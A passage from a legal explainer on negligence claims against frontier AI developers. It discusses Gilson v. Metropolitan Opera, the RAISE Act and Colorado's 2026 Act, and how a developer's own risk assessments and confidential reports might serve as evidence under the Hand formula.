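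The other obstacle is that breaking a promise in a framework may not be enough to prove negligence. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), an opera house had a policy that ushers should guide latecomers in the dark, and a patron was hurt when another patron fell on her. New York's highest court held that a company isn't negligent merely because it broke an internal rule stricter than ordinary care. A developer could argue the same about an unusually cautious framework. The injured person would reply that the opera house's rule was voluntary, while the RAISE Act requires a developer to follow its framework. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court appears to have considered them.

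Complying with the frontier laws does not prove that a developer was careful, because reasonable care may require precautions well beyond those the developer promised to take. Colorado's 2026 Act explicitly provides that compliance is not a defense to a violation of any other law.

#### Using the company's own risk assessment

A developer's published risk assessment may help an injured person's case more than a violation of the law does. If the developer wrote that its model could help criminals attack hospitals, it can hardly claim that a later attack of that kind was unforeseeable. A court would generally admit the assessment as evidence because it is the developer's own statement.

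The assessment might also help prove that a precaution was worth its cost. Suppose a developer estimated a 1-in-500 yearly chance of an attack causing $400 million in damage, and rejected a monitoring tool that cost $250,000 a year and would have halved that chance. The tool's expected yearly benefit was:

½ × (1 ÷ 500) × $400,000,000 = $400,000

The developer would look negligent under Hand's formula because the benefit exceeded the cost. Without the assessment, the injured person would have to pay experts to estimate the probability, and the developer's experts would dispute that estimate.

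The same document can help the defense. If the developer had estimated the chance at 1 in 5,000 after careful testing, the expected benefit would have been only $40,000, and rejecting the tool would have been easier to justify. The jury would also have an estimate made before the attack, which could help counter hindsight bias.

An injured person could also ask for unpublished material, such as the unredacted versions of the developer's documents and its confidential reports to the state. The state doesn't have to release those reports under public-records law, but that exemption doesn't expressly prevent a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copies in a lawsuit. The judge could limit who sees them.
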